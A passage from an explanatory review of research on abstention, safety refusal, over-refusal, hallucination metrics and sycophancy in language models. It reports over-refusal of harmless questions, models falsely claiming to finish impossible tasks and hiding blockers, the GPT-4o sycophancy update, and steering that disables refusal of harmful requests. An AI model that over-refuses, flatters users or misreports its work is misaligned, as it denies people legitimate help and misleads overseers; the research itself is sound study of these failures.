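| TriviaQA: correct | 63% | 52% | 49% | 57% | 42% |
| TriviaQA: wrong | 20% | 9% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| TriviaQA: abstains | 17% | 40% | 32% | 30% | 50% |
| Refused harmless XSTest questions | 26% | 60% | 12% | 15% | 75% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 66% | 42% | 50% | 67% | 35% |

Abstention training more than doubled the model's rate of refusing harmless questions. Safety training nearly doubled its rate of abstention on factual questions. Almost all the new abstentions replaced correct answers, so the model became less informative without hallucinating less. Safety training also increased abstention in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. Abstention training made Qwen refuse more harmless questions, but not Gemma, which was reported to refuse 83% of them before the training, a figure that is hard to believe.

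Teaching abstention first and safety second avoided most of the damage in all three models. The safety data probably works best last because it reduces the over-refusal that abstention training causes. Llama gave only 38% correct answers on TriviaQA after a single training run that mixed the two datasets. A side effect found with one training schedule may therefore not appear with another.

### The safety tax on reasoning

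The last row of the table shows another side effect of safety training, a loss of reasoning ability that researchers call the safety tax. It is related to the alignment tax that Ouyang and colleagues found in InstructGPT. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a model to reason made it more capable but less safe, and that subsequent safety training restored its safety but weakened its reasoning.

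*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. It cites an experiment with two safety datasets, in which the dataset that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more.

Safety training does not inevitably make a model worse at maths. In the experiment by Son and colleagues, it cut Llama's maths score from 65.5% to 50.3% but raised Qwen's from 62.6% to 71.1% and Gemma's from 47.6% to 50.9%. All three models scored lower on MMLU's academic questions, by between 1.5 and 14.5 points. Abstention training hurt maths more than safety training did, lowering Llama's score by 23 points and Qwen's by 25. These were ordinary chat models, though, and a long chain of reasoning may be easier to disrupt.

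*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) divides attempts to avoid the safety tax into better data and better training algorithms. Some teams collect safety examples written by a reasoning model, so the training answers still contain reasoning. Others freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning and train the rest. The survey reports that merging models worked best in one comparison of remedies for the broader alignment tax but still left a slight loss. Sun and colleagues' correction for conflicting gradients also kept the loss small.

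### A direction that controls refusal

Abstention and safety refusal may affect each other because they use the same parts of the network. To show that a pattern in the activations controls behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes. Finding the pattern isn't enough, because a model may hold information that it doesn't act on. In the forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a simple classifier used Llama 3.1 8B's activations to tell answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds, but the model itself abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

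*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) derives a direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations largely disabled refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones.

Refusal now looks more complicated than a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of declining, including responses to incomplete requests and to tasks that the model can't perform. The directions differed, yet adding any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly affected the reason the model gave. With the safety direction removed, the model still declined roughly 30–50% of the requests that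 were unsuitable for reasons other than safety. Removing a direction built from all 11 kinds reduced refusals much more, which suggests that the kinds share a core and that each adds something to it. None of the 11 kinds isolated questions whose answers the model didn't know.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied that case in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active far more often for one group than for the other.

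The researchers found "known" and "unknown" features that worked across all four types of name. For example, a "known" feature was active for LeBron James, and an "unknown" feature was active for Wilson Brown, an invented player. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names and, in one example, a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect, but led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in larger models.

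The features came from pretrained Gemma, so the model already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones before it was trained to abstain. Fine-tuning seems to have linked abstention to this existing signal. That may also be why Kang and colleagues' "I don't know" labels worked only when they matched the gaps in the model's knowledge, since random labels don't correspond to any such signal.

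### Whether the two kinds of declining share machinery

In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan compared refusal and abstention directly by extracting a direction for each from Llama 3.1 8B. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* that the two behaviours did not depend on the same main direction.

Several teams have measured the overlap with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found a similarity of 0.19 between the directions for missing knowledge and for harm in a small Qwen model. Lim and colleagues found 0.25 to 0.68 in three models, and Son and colleagues found 0.70 to 0.79 in six. Even 0.19 is well above the score for two random directions in a network of that size, which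 is typically about 0.02. The results vary widely partly because the methods differ. Son and colleagues report the layer where the two directions agree most, while Lim and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets, so their refusal direction may also capture differences in topic.

Interventions show that the overlap affects behaviour. Lim and colleagues built an abstention direction from harmless questions that had no answer, such as maths problems with no solution. Steering against it made the models abstain less, as intended, but they also answered 72–100% of harmful requests, nearly all of which they had previously refused. Steering with a random direction of the same strength had almost no effect. Some of the answers were harmless, and Qwen gave harmful answers to only 36% of the requests. Itai and colleagues also found the reverse effect. When they suppressed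 the harm direction, their model named a made-up actress for a film role that it had previously said it didn't recall.

Abstention and refusal still produce different responses. When Lim and colleagues asked Llama who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, steering it along the abstention direction made it deny that there was any record of such a person, while steering it along the refusal direction made it say it couldn't provide information on that. Son and colleagues found that the two separate mainly in the final layers, which suggests that the network computes whether to decline before it computes the reason.

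Lim and colleagues removed the part of the abstention direction that overlapped with refusal and steered the models again, but this only partly removed the side effect. Qwen and Gemma answered fewer harmful requests than with the full direction, though still more than without steering, and Llama's number barely fell. The measured overlap therefore can't be the whole cause.

These experiments change activations much more than training normally would, so they show that changing abstention can affect refusal, but not how often it does in practice. Son's training results also suggest a link, since teaching Llama and Qwen to abstain more made them refuse more harmless questions. Developers who reduce a model's needless "I don't know" answers should therefore check that it still refuses harmful requests, and those who teach it to abstain should check for over-refusal.

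## Measurements and incidents in deployed models

Companies publish little about how they trained their models, but anyone with access can test how often a released model refuses harmless requests, helps with harmful ones or invents facts. It is much harder to work out which part of the training is responsible.

### An audit of 21 open models

In May 2026, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reported both over-refusal and harmful compliance for 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from large developers such as Meta, Google and Alibaba, and from smaller ones in India, Korea, Japan and the Middle East. All were more than a year old at the time, so the results describe models well behind the best of 2026.

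Most of the prompts came from OR-Bench and from ToxiGen, a set of 250,000 statements about 13 social groups, half of them hateful. The researchers also used XSTest and a set of harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia. Llama 3.3 70B graded each answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, and Qwen2.5-32B regraded the answers as a check. The table shows some of the results on OR-Bench, from which the study used about 80,000 harmless prompts and 655 harmful ones.

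| | Refused harmless prompts | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.1% | 15.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.04% | 13.8% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The DeepSeek models almost never refused a harmless prompt but often answered harmful ones unsafely, while Llama 3 8B did the opposite. The Qwen2.5 models did well on both counts, and Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both.

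Across the 21 models, the correlation between the rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas call this their most fundamental result and conclude that over-refusal gives essentially no information about harmful compliance. That conclusion is too strong because the figure depends heavily on one model, Airavata. The published rates for the other 20 have a correlation of about −0.40, so models that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer unsafe answers. With so few models, this correlation could also be due to chance.

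Cui and colleagues had found a much closer link on OR-Bench, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. But the two studies measured different things. A response that corrects the premise of a harmful request counts as safe in the audit but as a failure to refuse in Cui's measure. The two results are compatible if some models have learned to handle harmful requests safely without refusing them. In any case, Qwen2.5's results show that a model can have low rates of both failures, at least on these prompts.

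Most of OR-Bench is fairly easy. Llama 3 8B refused 11% of the full set in the audit, but Cui and colleagues found that it refused 69% of the hard prompts. A model that refuses less than 1% of the full set may therefore still often refuse harmless requests that sound more suspicious.

The audit's XSTest rates also need correcting, because they appear to have been divided by all 450 questions instead of by the 250 harmless or 200 harmful ones. The paper gives Llama 3 8B's over-refusal rate as 4.22% and DeepSeek-R1-7B's harmful compliance rate as 12.44%. No whole number of answers out of 250 or 200 gives those percentages, but 19 and 56 out of 450 do, and the other published XSTest rates fit the same pattern. Dividing by the right totals gives 7.6% and 28%. The corrected DeepSeek figure is close to the model's 29.7% on OR-Bench, which suggests the correction is right.

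The two graders agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal, with a correlation of 0.99 across models, but only weakly about harmful compliance, at 0.36. On ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.11% of hateful prompts according to one grader and 1.12% according to the other. Most of the disagreement concerned answers that added a disclaimer or gave indirect help. One of the researchers read 50 XSTest answers on which the graders had supposedly disagreed, and agreed with the Llama grader on 47 and the Qwen grader on 41. Those counts add up to 88, but they should total at most 50, because two graders who label an answer differently can't both be right. The check doesn't show which grader to trust.

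Al Hasan and Biswas draw two further conclusions that go beyond their data. They argue that a model family's balance of refusals stays stable across generations and sizes, but Llama 3.3 70B is much closer to the permissive models than to Llama 3 8B, and the difference between families was not statistically significant in their test. They also report that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. In the published breakdown, however, only Airavata had a rate of unsafe answers that was clearly highest for a disability group. For most of the other models, the rate was highest for an ethnic or religious group or for women.

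### OpenAI's tests of its own models

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a product made of several models. A fast model, gpt-5-main, answers most questions, and a router sends harder ones to a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking.

The two models differ in how well they resist disguised harmful requests. OpenAI rewrote prompts that its models should refuse, using known tricks for getting around safety training. For requests about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking gave unsafe answers 0.5% of the time and gpt-5-main 6.6%. Among the older models, the reasoning model o3 also did better than GPT-4o, with 1.5% against 6.3%. The safety of an answer in ChatGPT can therefore depend on which model the router picks.

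These results give the share of answers that are "not unsafe", so a refusal counts as much as a safe and useful answer. They therefore don't measure over-refusal, unlike the human ratings that OpenAI collected when it compared GPT-5 with o3 to study safe completion.

OpenAI also tested the models on harder, multi-turn conversations resembling those on ChatGPT. gpt-5-main was significantly safer than GPT-4o on requests about illicit behaviour, which OpenAI credits to safe-completion training, but significantly less safe on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's reviewers judged the unsafe answers about exploitation to be low severity. An overall safety score would have hidden these opposite changes.

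To measure factual errors, OpenAI sampled prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, let the models browse the web, and had a grading model with web access check their answers. The share of claims with errors was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of answers with a major error was 78% lower. For gpt-5-main, these shares were 26% and 44% lower than for GPT-4o. People agreed with the grader on only 75% of claims, but OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed.

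The improvement was much smaller on SimpleQA without web access. The model gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 46% for o3, and 55% correctly, compared with 54%. The new model was therefore much more reliable in ordinary conversations with a search tool, but its factual recall had barely improved.

The card also covers cases where a model claims to have done something it has not, a kind of hallucination that matters more as models take on longer tasks. To discourage this, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. Some involved coding without the necessary access, some had broken search tools, and others referred to a missing image.

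| | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers when an image is missing | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive answers when browsing tools are broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers on impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model abstains (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

The gains are large on the first three tests, which closely resemble the training tasks. AbstentionBench, a public set of flawed or unanswerable questions, is less like those tasks, and gpt-5-thinking still failed to abstain on it 47% of the time, compared with 56% for o3. This is consistent with the training experiments, in which models learned abstention best for the kinds of question they were trained on.

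The problem has persisted in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". When the company announced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had stopped their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions.

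Results from different system cards are hard to combine into a trend because the tests change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures safe completion on "challenging prompts" and hallucination on cases that users had flagged, and the October card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (2026) uses the same headings. Flagged cases are useful because they come from real complaints, but they can make a new model look better than it is. If users flagged an older model's errors, a new model that makes just as many errors on other questions would still seem to have improved.

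### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a comparison of factual recall across developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which has 6,000 short questions on 42 subjects in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers kept those that were hard for leading models. They give the models being tested no search tool and tell them to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

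A grading model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. Two of the published measures are

score = 100 · (correct − wrong) / all questions
hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

The second formula excludes the questions that the model answered correctly and measures how often the model answered the rest wrongly rather than abstaining. By this formula, gpt-5-thinking's rate on SimpleQA would be 89% instead of 40%.

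In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The company's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. These rates are not the share of answers that are false, so the 59% does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra is wrong more often than right. A model's rate can rise because it has learned more.

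Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and abstains on the other 48. Its hallucination rate, measured as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, is 12/60, or 20%. Its developer then teaches it the answers to 36 of the questions it abstained on, and nothing else changes. It now gives 76 correct answers, the same 12 wrong ones and 12 abstentions, so its hallucination rate rises to 12/24, or 50%, even though the share of its attempted answers that are wrong falls from 23% to 14%.

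The same effect appears in the real scores. The next table adds Claude Fable 5.2, which leads on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use since October 2026. Missing figures are calculated from the published scores, so some are approximate.

| | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
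| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Fable has the highest hallucination rate of the four models, but it gives fewer wrong answers than Opus and far more correct answers than any of the others. The way the rate is calculated explains only part of the gap between the Google and Anthropic models, since Carbon answers about one question in 20 wrongly, compared with one in eight for Fable and one in six for Opus.

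Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The published score deducts one point for each wrong answer, which puts Fable first with 67, followed by Carbon with 54, Opus with 48 and Argon with 46. If a wrong answer did about three times as much harm as a correct one does good, Fable and the two Gemini models would be almost level and Opus would be far behind. Someone checking drug doses may prefer Carbon, and someone looking for leads to verify may prefer Fable.

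Very low rates don't require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. In the original paper, a model that abstained on every question would have placed fourth of 36 by score, because only three models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Leading models have improved greatly in a year. The best score is now 67, even though version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy.

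Part of that improvement came from the model guessing less. In September 2026, before the change of version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, but was only modestly more accurate. The test can't show what OpenAI changed to achieve this.

It also can't measure how often people get false answers in everyday use. Its questions are hard by design, most users don't tell a model to abstain when in doubt, and many products let the model search the web. OpenAI's checks on ChatGPT conversations come closer to ordinary use, but only the company can run them.

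### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company began rolling it back three days later. It gave its fullest explanation in a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including newer data and an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

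An invented example shows how this can happen when training adds rewards together. Suppose the starting model flatters the user 20% of the time. The main reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a frank one, while users' feedback scores it 0.3 higher. With β = 0.1, the formula for the ideal policy shows that training on the main reward alone cuts flattery to about 3%. If the developer gives each signal half the weight, a flattering answer scores 0.05 higher overall and flattery rises to 29%, even though the main reward itself hasn't changed.

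OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small groups of users who tried the new version in A/B tests, which compare two versions on randomly chosen users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no deployment test that measured sycophancy, and it released the new version based on the other results.

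The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this fault because they also relied on users' approval. If people enjoy flattery when they rate an answer, they will probably enjoy it when they try a new version. A test for sycophancy has to use a different standard, such as whether the model changes a correct answer when the user objects.

OpenAI restored an earlier version of the model and adjusted its system prompt, the instructions a company puts before every conversation. According to the GPT-5 card, such instructions are easy to change but have less effect than further training. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward.

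On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main and 0.040 for gpt-5-thinking. These scores may somewhat overstate the improvement, because training used a similar score as a reward. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These tests compare the two models more fairly, though GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than this reward.

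The incident is unusually good evidence about a training recipe, because OpenAI could compare the model before and after a known set of changes. But the update changed several things at once, and the company's explanation is its own judgement of which mattered. To test that explanation, OpenAI would need to retrain the model without the thumbs-up reward and keep everything else the same.

### What else differs between released models

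Gemini 4 Carbon gives far fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5. Google may have rewarded abstention more, or its model may be better at detecting which questions it can't answer correctly. The model may also adhere more strictly to the test's instruction to abstain. The two companies used different pretraining data, model designs and fine-tuning examples, and comparing the finished products can't separate the effects of these differences.

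A model's behavior can depend on its settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11% at high reasoning effort but 4% at medium effort, about the same as Argon's. Anyone who compared Carbon at high effort with another company's model at medium effort could mistake a difference in settings for a difference in training. System prompts can cause the same mistake, as OpenAI's added instructions in Codex illustrate.

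Companies also put separate classifiers around a model to block dangerous requests or answers. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, shows how these classifiers can hide a gap in the model's own training. SecureBio tested several versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards. With the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every one.

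Versions with the full production safeguards refused all of these requests both before and after the fix. Someone testing only those versions might have credited the safety training, even though the early model would usually have complied without those safeguards. External filters are a sensible second defence, but outsiders need access to the model without them to judge what training has achieved.

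Some pairs of released models come closer to a controlled experiment. DeepSeek-R1-32B and Alibaba's chat version of Qwen2.5-32B share the same pretraining, because DeepSeek made its model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on the outputs of its own reasoning model. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, both refused less than 0.2% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, but DeepSeek's model gave unsafe answers to 15.7% of the harmful ones, while Alibaba's gave none. Since the models have the same pretraining and size, fine-tuning almost certainly explains the gap. However, the two companies' fine-tuning differed in nearly every respect, so the comparison doesn't show which examples or rewards made Alibaba's model safer.

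A model's limited ability can also be mistaken for good training. In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

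METR was judging catastrophic risk, but inability can also be mistaken for safety when measuring everyday refusals or factual errors. For example, GPT-3 seemed safer than InstructGPT on a request about shoplifting only because it couldn't follow the request. If a model causes little harm because it lacks the ability, its record is weak evidence about how the same training would work on a more capable model.
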